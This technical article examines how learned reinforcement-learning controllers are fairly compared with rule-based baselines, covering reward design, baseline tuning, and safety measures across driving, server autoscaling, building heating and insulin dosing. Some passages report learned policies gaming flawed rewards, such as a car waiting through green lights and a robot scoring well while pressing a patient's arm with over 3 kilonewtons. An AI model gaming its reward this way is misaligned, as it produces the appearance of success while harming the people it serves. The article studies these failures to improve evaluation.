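The reward function used by Isele and colleagues would favour driving only if the car crashed no more often than the drunk teenager, roughly once per 2,000 km, if the crash penalty on their 20-metre route were about 180,000 points instead of the 10 they used. Designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. A car crashes constantly at the start of training, so with a penalty that large, the learning algorithm would correctly find that staying still is best and might never learn to drive.

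Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, keep the penalty low for this reason. Completing the route earns 100 points. A collision subtracts 1 and ends the episode, so the car can't earn the remaining points. A car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0, so the reward function fails the ordering test.

Even so, the trained controller was much safer than two earlier planners trained by reinforcement learning, with a vehicle-collision figure of 0.36 against their 2.42 and 2.55. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, had a lower figure of 0.18, but it drove more slowly and had information about the upcoming traffic scenarios that the learned planners lacked. Failing the ordering test means that a high return cannot show that a trained controller is safe enough to use, but it doesn't prove that the controller is dangerous.

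Two other papers, *DriveMind* (2025) and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), tested a reward that gives −1 for a collision and nothing otherwise, and the resulting policies stayed almost stationary. A perfect drive and a parked car both score 0 under this reward, so the car has nothing to gain by moving. These results show that a reward needs to include points for progress. They are weak evidence on whether a heavy collision penalty would keep a car from moving if it also earned points for arriving.

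Knox and colleagues anticipate the objection and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as driving improves. They argue that the true reward describes the task, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They leave it to later work to show that these approaches succeed in practice.

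*CORAL* (2026) changes its reward weights during training, but its bonus for reaching the goal grows by a factor of $1 + 0.4k$ at stage $k$. Unless the crash penalty grows too, the reward function accepts more risk in later stages, which is the opposite of what Knox and colleagues propose.

A tester can avoid much of this dispute by scoring both controllers with a fixed reward whose risk tolerance people have agreed on. This need not be the reward used to train the learned controller.

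### Missing terms and shaping terms

An outcome with no term in the reward effectively has a penalty weight of zero. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers whose rewards left out passenger comfort, so those rewards don't penalise violent braking. Such an omission can favour the learned controller in a comparison with a rule, because engineers may have written the rule to protect things that nobody thought to put in the reward, such as a compressor that wears out if it starts too often. A useful precaution is to list everything the baseline protects and check that each item has a term in the reward or is measured separately.

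*Reward shaping* adds points for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Thirteen of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed did this. One of the 13 penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues instead recommend, as the standard textbooks do, rewarding outcomes and leaving the method to the learning algorithm.

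Jaeger and colleagues found that in some training runs with the reward from Roach, a popular learned driving planner, the car learned to sit through a green light and wait for the next red one. The reward encourages the car to match a target speed, which is zero at a red light.

Reward shaping can also distort a comparison with a rule-based controller. A hand-designed controller that keeps slightly to one side of the lane would lose reward at every step, even if it arrived as quickly and safely as the learned one.

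One form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the terms in between cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only the starting state matters, and two controllers tested from the same start receive the same addition. Muslimani and colleagues prove a similar result for episodes that never end. The ranking is safe only if the controllers share the same distribution of starting states. Finding a potential that actually speeds up learning takes detailed knowledge of the task, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out.

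Practice seems to have changed little since 2021. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that most driving rewards still combine everything into one number. Abouelazm and colleagues found only one framework for validating driving rewards, the checks by Knox and colleagues, and considered those checks hard to carry out by hand in complex traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, recommends defining success first and then adding only the necessary terms.

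### Tuning the reward until the policy looks good

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each group trained a policy, watched it, adjusted the reward and repeated this until the behaviour was satisfactory. The final reward may therefore suit only the algorithm, training time and simulator used to tune it. Scoring other controllers on that reward is unfair, including a rule-based baseline that nobody tuned for it.

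Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may use it to adjust shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, or to correct the true reward when a policy's behaviour reveals something about what people want.

Five years later, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe trial and error as common, even among experts. They propose asking why each objective matters until only basic outcomes remain, such as journey time and collisions. The designer then chooses measurable quantities to represent those outcomes. To set the weights, a person compares invented episodes in pairs and picks one from each pair, and each choice rules out some possible weights.

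Other researchers have automated the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods. Most use a language model to write a reward function, then train a policy with it and revise the code based on the results. The researchers found that policies with high benchmark scores could still behave badly. A simulated robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

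On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies passed the same 75% mark, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted controllers reached similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so a faulty reward can inflate the score of a rule-based controller as well as that of a learned policy.

### Replacing the parked car with the baseline

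When a working rule already exists, the alternative to the learned controller is the rule, and its return should take the place of the parked car's. Let $G_{\text{base}}$ be the baseline's average return, $G_{\text{good}}$ the learned controller's return in a normal episode, and $G_{\text{fail}}$ its return in an episode with a serious failure. The two controllers have the same expected return when the learned one fails in a fraction $q$ of episodes:

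$$q = \frac{G_{\text{good}} - G_{\text{base}}}{G_{\text{good}} - G_{\text{fail}}}$$

In the example from Muslimani and colleagues, a success returned 10 and a crash −50. A controller that crashes on one trip in six and succeeds on the rest therefore averages 0, the same as a parked car. To match a slow but reliable rule that scores 8, it can crash on only one trip in 30. A better baseline lowers this break-even crash rate because it leaves less reward to gain.

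The Brussels heat pump is a less artificial example. Suppose a learned controller normally performs like the SAC policy trained at a weight of 2, but sometimes leaves the heating off for the whole fortnight. The scores below come from the earlier comparison, and lower scores are better.

| Penalty weight | PI baseline | SAC, normal | Heating off | Tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 121 | 102 | 48 | Any |
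| 0.2 | 132 | 104 | 478 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 238 | 127 | 4,780 | 2.4% |

At the lowest weight, the reward fails the ordering test because the unheated house scores best. At a weight of 0.2, the learned controller could leave the family without heat in one fortnight out of 13 and still match the baseline's reward. At a weight of 2, it could do so in about one fortnight out of 42.

Raising the weight further barely lowers the tolerated failure rate. A heavier weight increases the penalty for an unheated fortnight, but it also increases SAC's reward for staying closer to the temperature band the rest of the time. However large the weight, the tolerated failure rate never falls below about 1.9%, or one fortnight in 52. The break-even weight compares averages, so it would not show this limit. A household that wants a stricter standard would need a separate penalty for losing the heating, or a direct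 limit on how often it may happen.

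## Choosing and tuning the rule-based baseline

Changing one number in a rule-based baseline can reverse its comparison with a learned controller. Server scaling gives a simple example. Large websites run several identical copies of a program, called *replicas*, and an autoscaler adds replicas when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, includes an autoscaler based on this rule:

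$$n_{t+1} = \left\lceil n_t \times \frac{x_t}{x^*} \right\rceil$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of replicas, $x_t$ is their average processor use, $x^*$ is the target an engineer chooses, and the brackets mean rounding up. A lower target keeps more spare capacity.

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates a service whose processor use, in percent, is 5 plus 0.7 times the number of requests each replica handles per minute. The table applies this formula to three versions of the rule, assuming steady traffic of 200 requests per minute and a learned controller that always runs four replicas.

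| Target | Replicas | Requests per minute that bring processor use to 100% | Learned controller's spending compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 814 | 33% lower |
| 70% | 3 | 407 | 33% higher |
| 90% | 2 | 271 | 100% higher |

The learned controller behaves identically in all three comparisons, but its apparent strengths depend on the baseline. It looks efficient compared with the 30% rule, which is overcautious. It looks safe compared with the 90% rule, because a jump to 300 requests per minute overloads that rule's two replicas but not the learned controller's four. The 70% rule also handles the jump and costs less than the learned controller.

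### Setting up the rule

The first candidate is the rule already in use. For server scaling this is easy to identify, since Kubernetes installations commonly rely on the processor-based autoscaler (*ScaleBench*, 2026). Where no rule is in use, the tester should try several simple ones, because a more elaborate rule isn't always stronger. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated the cooling plant of an office in Brisbane, Australia. In the test week, the plant used 5,609 and 5,639 kWh under two common rules for adjusting the chilled water temperature, 5,606 kWh with the temperature fixed, and 5,596 kWh under the learned controller. The learned controller beat the worse rule by 0.8%, but the fixed setting by only 0.2%.

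The rule should then receive the same observations as the learned controller, act at the same interval and have the same limits on its actions, but it can meet these conditions and still be a poor rule. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) gives its rule the same inputs, limits and comfort band as its learned controllers. But when people are at home, the rule raises the heating setpoint only once a room is more than half a degree below the band. Because it reacts only after a violation, a learned controller can beat it on safety without being especially good. An obvious alternative to test would be a rule that reacts while the room is still half a degree inside the band. The study tuned the learning algorithms with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, but took the rule from an earlier paper.

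A rule should be tuned under different conditions from those in the final test, because tuning it on the same weather or traffic gives it an unfair advantage. *ARGOS* (2026), a study of controllers for distributed computing services, uses three random seeds to choose the best of nine fixed settings, five others to train the learned controllers, and five more for the final test. It also labels its two other baselines as untuned. The tuned baseline still has one advantage, because the researchers chose its setting separately for each type of workload, which an operator may not know in advance.

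A rule with one adjustable number may need a few dozen runs to tune, while a neural network may need millions of simulated steps, so equal tuning budgets cannot mean equal numbers of steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving the baseline at least as much care and computation as the new method, and stating the budget. Its example is 30 validation runs across three traffic scenarios, followed by a final test on five unseen traffic seeds. For a simple rule, the tester can reasonably stop when further trials no longer improve the validation results, and report how many trials that took.

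The tester should tune the rule on the same score that will decide the comparison. If the decision depends on a limit on safety cost, the tester can pick the best-performing setting that stayed within the limit on the validation runs. The report should still include several other settings, because a learned controller that beats one setting may only match a compromise that another setting offers. Together, the settings trace the rule's own *frontier*, the set of results that no other available result beats on both performance and safety cost.

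### Six algorithms and one autoscaler

In RLScale-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a service runs between one and ten replicas, and a controller can change the number every 15 seconds. The learned controllers receive six measurements: processor use, memory use, request rate, response time, error rate and the number of replicas. They can add or remove at most two replicas at a time. The rule receives only processor use and the number of replicas, and its target is 70% processor use.

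A step counts as a violation if the 95th-percentile response time (the time within which 95% of requests finish) reaches 500 milliseconds, or if the error rate exceeds 5%. The reward subtracts 0.01 for each running replica and 1 for a violation, so one violation lowers the reward as much as 100 replicas running for one step.

The researchers trained six algorithms (PPO, SAC, DDPG, DQN, A2C and TD3) with five seeds each, using the same network size and 50,000 training steps for all. They trained on only one workload, "variable", in which traffic wanders at random between 30 and 250 requests per minute. The learned controllers had not been trained on the other five workloads before testing. Each table cell gives average spending in thousandths of a dollar, then the average number of violations.

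| Workload | Rule | PPO | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.2 / 0 | 3.1 / 0 | 3.6 / 0 | 1.1 / 0.9 |
| Periodic | 2.5 / 0 | 3.4 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 1.1 / 753.5 |
| Ramp (steady rise) | 3.3 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 | 4.3 / 0 | 1.1 / 988.6 |
| Variable | 3.2 / 10.8 | 3.6 / 12.6 | 4.1 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 791.9 |
| Bursty | 2.5 / 30.0 | 3.1 / 13.7 | 3.7 / 8.1 | 1.1 / 125.0 |
| Flash (one sudden spike) | 2.1 / 15.0 | 3.0 / 19.1 | 3.9 / 18.9 | 1.1 / 300.0 |

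On the constant, periodic and ramp workloads, neither the rule nor PPO had any violations, but PPO cost 18% to 41% more, so replacing the rule there would waste money.

On bursty traffic, by contrast, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but spent 24% more. SAC, DQN and A2C also had fewer violations than the rule. The rule did so badly that a controller choosing actions at random had only slightly more violations, 33.4 on average, though the random controller spent more than twice as much as the rule.

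Zhang and colleagues say that the learned controllers also help on the flash workload, but their results don't support this. The rule averaged 15.0 violations, and the six algorithms averaged from 18.9 to 300. Results vary enough between training seeds that PPO and SAC may be about as safe as the rule here, but both spent more.

DDPG had the lowest cost on every workload because it never ran more than one replica, but it had 989 violations on the ramp workload. The headline finding that the rule costs least therefore holds only after the researchers exclude unsafe policies, which they define as those averaging at least 100 violations. Excluding DDPG is sensible, but on constant traffic it had 0.9 violations, far below the cut-off, and cost half as much as the rule. It is excluded from the constant-traffic comparison only if the average covers all six workloads.

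Zhang and colleagues attribute DDPG's failure partly to the form of its output. DDPG produces a continuous number, which the benchmark converts into one of five whole-number changes, so small adjustments to the policy often don't affect the reward. This can't be the full explanation, because SAC's output is converted the same way and SAC had the fewest violations on both variable and bursty traffic. They acknowledge that 50,000 steps may also have been too few.

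On workloads outside training, PPO had no violations when traffic was steady or changed gradually, but averaged 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on flash traffic. SAC handled bursts better by keeping more replicas running, between 3.2 and 3.8 on average. Zhang and colleagues call these extra replicas a "transfer tax" and argue that the rule avoids it because it was never trained. But the rule can still be wrong for new conditions. With the same 70% target, it had no violations on three workloads and 30 on bursty traffic. A target that an engineer chose after watching a quiet month might not suit busier traffic, and an algorithm trained on that month would have the same problem.

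### How far the benchmark's numbers hold up

The word "calibrated" in the paper's title refers to a single target, 70%, which Zhang and colleagues chose as the default production configuration. They report no results at other targets. The official Kubernetes reference gives 80% as the default when a user specifies nothing.

In this simulator, one replica has a processor use of 75% at 100 requests per minute, the average on the constant workload. The benchmark's rule has a 70% target, so it runs two replicas. With an 80% target, one would be enough at that traffic level, although random variation would sometimes call for a second. This could cut the rule's spending by up to half, and DDPG's results suggest that one replica would rarely cause a violation.

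On bursty traffic, the missing settings are those that would make the rule spend more. A target of about 56% would raise its spending by roughly 24%, matching PPO. If the rule then had fewer violations than PPO's 13.7, PPO's advantage would come from buying more capacity, whereas if it had more, PPO would be using its capacity better. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

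The formula also leaves out parts of the real autoscaler. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler makes no change when processor use is within 10% of the target. When traffic falls, it uses the highest number of replicas recommended over the previous five minutes, or 20 decisions at the default interval. This would keep replicas running between closely spaced bursts. The real autoscaler might therefore have fewer violations than the benchmark's rule but spend more, which would narrow its differences from PPO on both scores.

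The action limits are also unequal. Measured processor use can't exceed 100%, so when two replicas are overloaded, the rule computes $2 \times 100/70$ and rounds up to three. A learned controller can go straight to four. The rule averaged between two and three replicas, so it could often add fewer in response to a burst than the other controllers could, although it can make larger changes when it has many replicas.

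The rule and the learned controllers also had different objectives. Judging by the spending figures, PPO ran about half a replica more than the rule on average on bursty traffic, which subtracts about 1.3 points from its return over 240 steps. It had 16.3 fewer violations, which adds 16.3 points. PPO was therefore clearly ahead on the reward that the learned controllers trained on, and anyone tuning the rule for that reward would have tried a lower target.

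Some of the numbers can't be right as described. An episode has 240 steps and each violation is one step, so an episode can have at most 240 violations, yet the table contains averages of up to 989. On variable traffic, the rule averages 10.8 violations with a standard deviation of exactly zero over five runs. Every run would therefore need to have 10.8 violations, which is impossible for a count. Possibly each run's figure is an average over several longer episodes, and the rule faced the same traffic in every run. In that case, the zero standard deviation doesn't show how much the rule's results would vary with new traffic.

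The spending figures have a similar problem. At the stated price of $0.01 per replica per step, one replica running for 240 steps would cost $2.40, but the paper reports a total of $0.0011 for DDPG, about 2,000 times less. It also equates this price with $0.04 per processor-hour, but $0.01 every 15 seconds is $2.40 an hour.

The spending comparisons are probably still valid. DDPG's figure is the amount spent on one replica, and dividing the rule's spending by it gives 1.9 to 3.0 replicas, which agrees with the reported averages of 2.0 to 3.0. The order of the controllers on bursty traffic is also fairly solid for the traffic used, because PPO's violations varied by only 5.6 between seeds and the gap was 16.3. A reader can conclude that this setting of the rule was cheaper than the four algorithms that learned to scale reliably, and that all four were safer in bursts. The figures don't give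 violations per hour or dollars saved, and they leave open whether longer training would beat a rule with a properly chosen target.

### Gains that shrink after retuning

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 tuned the hand-designed controller more carefully. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared learned and hand-designed controllers for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Among the earlier papers it surveyed, four compared a learned controller with a geometric one, which calculates thrust and rotation from the laws of motion. All four optimised only the learned controller for the task's objective.

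Kunapuli and colleagues used Optuna to tune the geometric controller's eight adjustable numbers on the same reward and flight paths as the learned controller. The learned controller had 275,717 adjustable numbers and trained for 200 million steps. For a quadrotor carrying a fixed arm, the average rewards over 1,000 simulated flights, out of a maximum of 15, were:

| Controller | Reward |
|---|---|
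| Geometric, tuned by hand | 13.49 |
| Learned | 13.62 |
| Geometric, tuned on the same reward | 13.79 |

Tuning changed the winner, although all three results are close. On a quadrotor without the arm, however, the learned controller stayed ahead of the tuned geometric one, 14.20 to 13.45. It was also much better at catching a ball with 0.79 seconds' notice, succeeding 65% of the time against 30%, but with two seconds' notice the two were nearly equal. The hand-designed controller was more accurate once settled, while the learned one recovered faster from a large disturbance. An average over a whole flight combines settled accuracy and recovery speed.

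Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal in a case about cooling an office before electricity prices rise. Compared with a fixed temperature of 24 °C, their learned controller reduced spending by 5.6%, but a hand-tuned rule that held 22 °C in cheap hours and 25 °C in expensive ones reduced it by 12.0%. In a case with a tank for storing chilled water, the better of two trained controllers saved 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best rule, but the other saved only 4.0%. A schedule calculated with perfect knowledge of the week ahead saved 17.4%, so the better controller achieved only about 13% of the additional savings possible beyond the best rule. Calculating such a near-optimal schedule first can show whether a controller is worth training.

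*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-examined three influential learned systems for server management under conditions closer to real use. In one test with delayed measurements, the learned system appeared to have a roughly fortyfold advantage over an equivalent of the Kubernetes autoscaler. Khilji et al. warn that results like this often occur because the baseline collapsed, so they are weak evidence that the learned system tolerates delay. When the gain is very large, testers should check how the rule behaved.

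These studies set out to test baselines, so they may overstate how often a gain disappears. But many papers provide no comparison to check. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) surveys 50 works, of which 24 compare reinforcement learning numerically with a traditional method. Reinforcement learning did better in 16 of the 24, but the survey doesn't establish that every traditional method was well tuned.

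Some researchers deliberately leave the baseline untuned. In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) gave a classical controller and four learning algorithms the same objective, but kept the classical controller's weights identical across very different machines to avoid favouring it. The classical controller became unstable in a test that combined actuator limits with behaviour missing from its model, while all the learned controllers stayed stable. Because the controllers shared an objective, this is a fair test of that particular design, but it doesn't show whether more cautious weights could have kept the machine stable.

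### Controllers with different information

The information a controller receives can matter more than its tuning. In the quadrotor study, both controllers normally received the next ten points of the path they had to follow. Without those points, the learned controller's average reward fell from 13.62 to 11.56, a much larger change than the 0.3 the geometric controller gained from tuning. If only the learned controller received the upcoming path, the comparison would mostly measure the value of knowing the path.

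The PI loop in the Brussels house was at a disadvantage because it received no forecasts. An engineer could partly compensate for this, without any learning, by raising the setpoint two hours before the band tightens. Testing this version as well would show how much of the learned controller's advantage came from access to the schedule.

Giving a controller more information does not always improve every measure. Fox and colleagues compared insulin controllers with and without meal announcements, using PID loops tuned for each simulated patient. When a meal is announced, a standard formula sets an insulin dose for it. The risk score below penalises both high and low glucose, and the last column is the share of ten-day rollouts in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL.

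| Controller | Median risk | Median time below 70 mg/dL | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, no announcements | 8.86 | 1.98% | 0.12% |
| Learned, no announcements | 6.50 | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| PID, with announcements | 8.31 | 3.23% | 0.00% |
| Learned, with announcements | 4.24 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The announcements removed the PID loop's catastrophic failures in these tests, but the loop then kept patients' glucose too low for longer. The learned controller had lower risk than the PID loop both with and without announcements, so this advantage doesn't depend on unequal information. Its patients also spent less time below 70 mg/dL in both comparisons.

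Comparing controllers that receive different information can still be useful if needing less information is one controller's intended advantage. Meal announcements require a patient to count carbohydrates and report every meal, so a controller that does as well without them saves the patient effort. Researchers should then state that the two controllers need different input from the patient, and also test both with the same information to show what learning itself contributed.

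### The deployed rule as it stands

An operator deciding whether to replace a controller wants to know how the new one compares with the one now running. Retuning the old rule first would compare the new controller with one that isn't in use. In some settings nobody can retune the rule quickly, since a change to an insulin pump, for example, may need approval. A rule that has run for years may also contain protections that a tester would not think to include in a new version.

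*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) takes this approach on a fusion machine that holds hot gas in place with magnets. It compares a learned controller with the machine's regular PID loop within the same seven runs. Both kept the position error to millimetres, and the learned controller used less voltage. Because the test used the real machine and its own PID loop, the baseline was not a weak imitation of the rule. However, the PID loop always controlled the first 100 milliseconds and the learned controller the next 100, so a change in the gas during the run could explain part of the difference.

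The argument against using only the deployed rule as the baseline is that its faults may be easy to fix. If engineers have neglected the rule and its target has been wrong for years, almost any new controller will look good by comparison. The operator may then buy and maintain a neural network when changing one number would have done nearly as well.

Testing the rule both before and after tuning separates the savings due to tuning from those due to learning. In another of Zhao and colleagues' cases, a plant with a fixed cooling-water temperature used 12,225 kWh in a week. A tuned rule that followed the weather used 12,030 kWh, and the learned controller used 11,865 kWh. Tuning the rule therefore saved 195 kWh, and the learned controller saved a further 165 kWh. Comparing the learned controller only with the fixed-temperature rule would credit learning with all 360 kWh, more than twice its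 share. The split is approximate, because Zhao and colleagues caution that differences this small are comparable to the errors in their model.

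## Choosing the performance and safety measures

Because the return mixes performance with safety, a test report should also give the separate quantities that went into it.

### Performance in physical units

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, by Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), compares a rule with controllers trained by PPO and SAC. The study simulates eight zones at a residential test site in Morocco, and the reward at each ten-minute step is

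$$r_t = -\,\omega\,\lambda_E P_t \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T \sum_{i=1}^{8} c_{i,t}$$

Here $P_t$ is the power used for heating and cooling, and $c_{i,t}$ is how many degrees zone $i$'s temperature is outside the range 20 to 26 °C. The constants $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_T$ scale the two terms, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets their relative importance. The paper gives no value of $\omega$ for its main comparison, so a return would be hard to interpret. The energy totals can be interpreted without knowing $\omega$. Over a simulated year, the rule-based controller used 8,330 kWh, PPO 8,126 kWh and SAC 6,034 kWh.

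A useful report gives the return as used in training, the return with the penalty terms removed, and each term in its own unit, such as kilowatt-hours, dollars or minutes. The two returns also offer a quick check of whether the ranking depends on the penalty weight. If one controller is ahead on both, it is also ahead at every weight between zero and the one used in training.

These totals should be undiscounted, like the safety cost. Ziadi and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, which would give the first day 76% of the weight in a yearly total. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounted sums but report undiscounted rewards and safety costs for the finished policies.

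Researchers often normalise returns so that they can compare results across tasks. A common formula is

$$S = \frac{G - G_{\text{low}}}{G_{\text{high}} - G_{\text{low}}}$$

where $G_{\text{low}}$ is the return of a weak reference, such as random actions, and $G_{\text{high}}$ is that of a strong one, such as the baseline. The score hides how far apart the references are, so a gain of 0.5 could be one kilowatt-hour or a thousand. It also changes when someone retunes the baseline, even if the learned controller stays the same.

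Percentage changes have a similar weakness because they don't show the absolute level. PPO reduced the share of steps in violation by 67% compared with the rule, from 46.6% to 15.4%. A fall from 3% to 1% is also a 67% reduction, but in a far more comfortable building. For returns, a percentage change may be meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary. Returns of −100 and −90 differ by 10%, but if a bonus for each completed step adds 1,100 to both, they differ by 1%.

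### Ways to measure violations

Suppose a test has $T$ steps of length $\Delta t$, with safety cost $c_t$ at step $t$. The simplest measure is the share of steps in violation:

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[c_t > 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This share is easy to explain, but a room a tenth of a degree too cold counts the same as one ten degrees too cold.

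The total safety cost, $C = \sum_t c_t$, reflects the size of each violation only if $c_t$ does. In some of Tomilin and colleagues' robot tasks, the safety cost is 1 for every step in violation, while in others it grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazard. A total of 25 therefore means 25 bad steps in one task and something else in another. The total also roughly doubles if the tester records twice as often. Multiplying each violation by its duration fixes that problem:

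$$D = \sum_t c_t\,\Delta t$$

For temperatures, the unit is the degree-hour, the same as the kelvin-hour used earlier. This measure gives the same value, four degree-hours, for eight hours at half a degree too cold and for one hour at four degrees too cold.

The worst excursion, $M = \max_t c_t$, distinguishes them but doesn't account for how long an excursion lasts. A single faulty sensor reading can determine $M$, and longer tests tend to give higher values because they include more chances for an extreme.

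For $N$ episodes with total safety costs $C_1, \dots, C_N$, a tester can also report the share of episodes with any violation:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i > 0]$$

The share of episodes with at least one violation suits outcomes that should never happen, such as a crash. It doesn't count anything after the first violation, and it depends on episode length. If each day has an independent 1% chance of a violation, 1% of one-day episodes contain one, compared with 97% of one-year episodes.

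The longest run of consecutive violations shows whether the trouble was brief or prolonged. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two paths through a simple task, in which each step inside a forbidden zone has a safety cost of 1. The paths have similar total safety costs, but the longest stay in the zone is eight steps on one path and three on the other. The measure they propose for training is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC):

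$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{B}\!\left[\max_{\tau \in B} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

Here $B$ is a batch of training episodes, $d_\tau$ is the longest run of violations in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the length of that episode. Because the formula takes the largest value in each batch, bigger batches tend to give higher scores. Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms, two of which collected at least ten episodes per training round while the other three collected one. This difference may have raised the scores of the two with larger batches. For a finished controller, it is enough to report the longest run of violations in the test. The main weakness of this measure is that any brief recovery resets the count, so a room that warms up for ten minutes every hour has only short runs, even if it is cold for most of the day.

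Averages over episodes can hide a few very bad ones. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst tail. If $C_{(1)}$ is the highest total safety cost, $C_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha N$$

CVaR separates the two heating controllers described earlier, which both averaged 7 kelvin-hours a week. Over the worst tenth of weeks, the steady controller averages 7 and the one with a terrible week in ten averages 70. A tester should check how the software calculates CVaR. Eckel and colleagues define it as the average of all results at or above a cut-off. When nine results in ten are zero, the cut-off can also be zero, and the average then covers every week and is 7 again. CVaR also needs many episodes, since the worst tenth of 20 episodes is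 only two.

The same problem arises across rooms or patients. If $D_j$ is the total for room or patient $j$, the tester can report $\max_j D_j$ beside the average. The maximum shows how badly the worst-off room or patient fares, but not how many others fare nearly as badly.

Finally, a report should separate violations during training from those of the finished controller. The usual measure for training is the cost rate, which is the sum of all safety costs divided by the number of training steps:

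$$\rho_c = \frac{\sum_{\text{training}} c_t}{\text{number of training steps}}$$

If the controller trains in simulation, violations during training harm nobody and have little bearing on a decision to install it. If it learns on real equipment, they are part of the harm it causes. A rule needs no training, but an engineer who tunes it on real equipment may also cause violations, and the tester should count those too. A low cost rate does not guarantee that the final policy is safe, because the rate averages over many earlier versions of the controller.

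### Two controllers that swap places

Suppose two heating controllers each run for ten winter days, with hourly temperature readings. Controller A leaves the room half a degree too cold for four hours before dawn every day. Controller B keeps the room within the temperature band for nine days but leaves it five degrees too cold for three hours on the tenth.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
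| Share of steps in violation | 16.7% | 1.25% | B |
| Total degree-hours | 20 | 15 | B |
| Days with any violation | 100% | 10% | B |
| Longest run | 4 hours | 3 hours | B |
| Worst excursion | 0.5 °C | 5 °C | A |
| Degree-hours on the worst tenth of days | 2 | 15 | A |

B is ahead on four measures and A on two. If the designer squares the violations before adding them, the totals become 10 for A and 75 for B, so A moves ahead on that measure too.

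The choice should depend on how the harm arises. Most people would barely notice if the house were half a degree too cold before dawn, so the worst excursion matters more here than the number of cold hours. If damage builds up slowly, as when food sits slightly too warm in a cold store, duration matters more. A single measure may not be enough. In the insulin trials, meal announcements improved the PID loop's results on one safety measure and worsened them on another.

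The tester should choose the main measure before seeing any results. Otherwise, with so many measures available, they could easily find one that favours the controller they prefer.

### Eight zones and a 46.6% violation rate

Ziadi and colleagues count a step as a violation if any of the eight zones is outside the band. They also report degree-hours for each zone over the year.

| Controller | Energy saved | Steps in violation | Degree-hours in the median zone |
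|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | – | 46.6% | Not stated |
| PPO | 2.4% | 15.4% | 615 |
| SAC | 27.6% | 37.8% | 4,513 |

Both learned controllers beat the rule-based baseline on energy and the share of steps in violation. But under SAC, a 16-square-metre zone with up to eight occupants accumulated 10,713 degree-hours of violation. That zone was outside the temperature band for at most 37.8% of the year, or about 3,310 hours, so it was at least 3.2 degrees outside on average during those hours. Ziadi and colleagues attribute this to the crowd warming the room quickly, which SAC fails to anticipate.

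The text gives no degree-hours for the rule, so we can't tell whether SAC did better or worse on this measure. Rooms under SAC left the band less often but may have gone much further outside it. The rule reacts only once an occupied room is half a degree outside the band, so a room can stay at 19.6 °C all evening, which adds many steps in violation but very few degree-hours.

The rule's 46.6% is also hard to interpret because the rule deliberately lets temperatures leave the band. When a zone is unoccupied, the rule sets heating to 18 °C and cooling to 27 °C to save energy. The scoring applies the 20–26 °C band at all hours, so it counts these intended temperature changes as violations when they fall outside the band. The learned controllers trained on a penalty that used the same band all day, which gives them an advantage on this measure.

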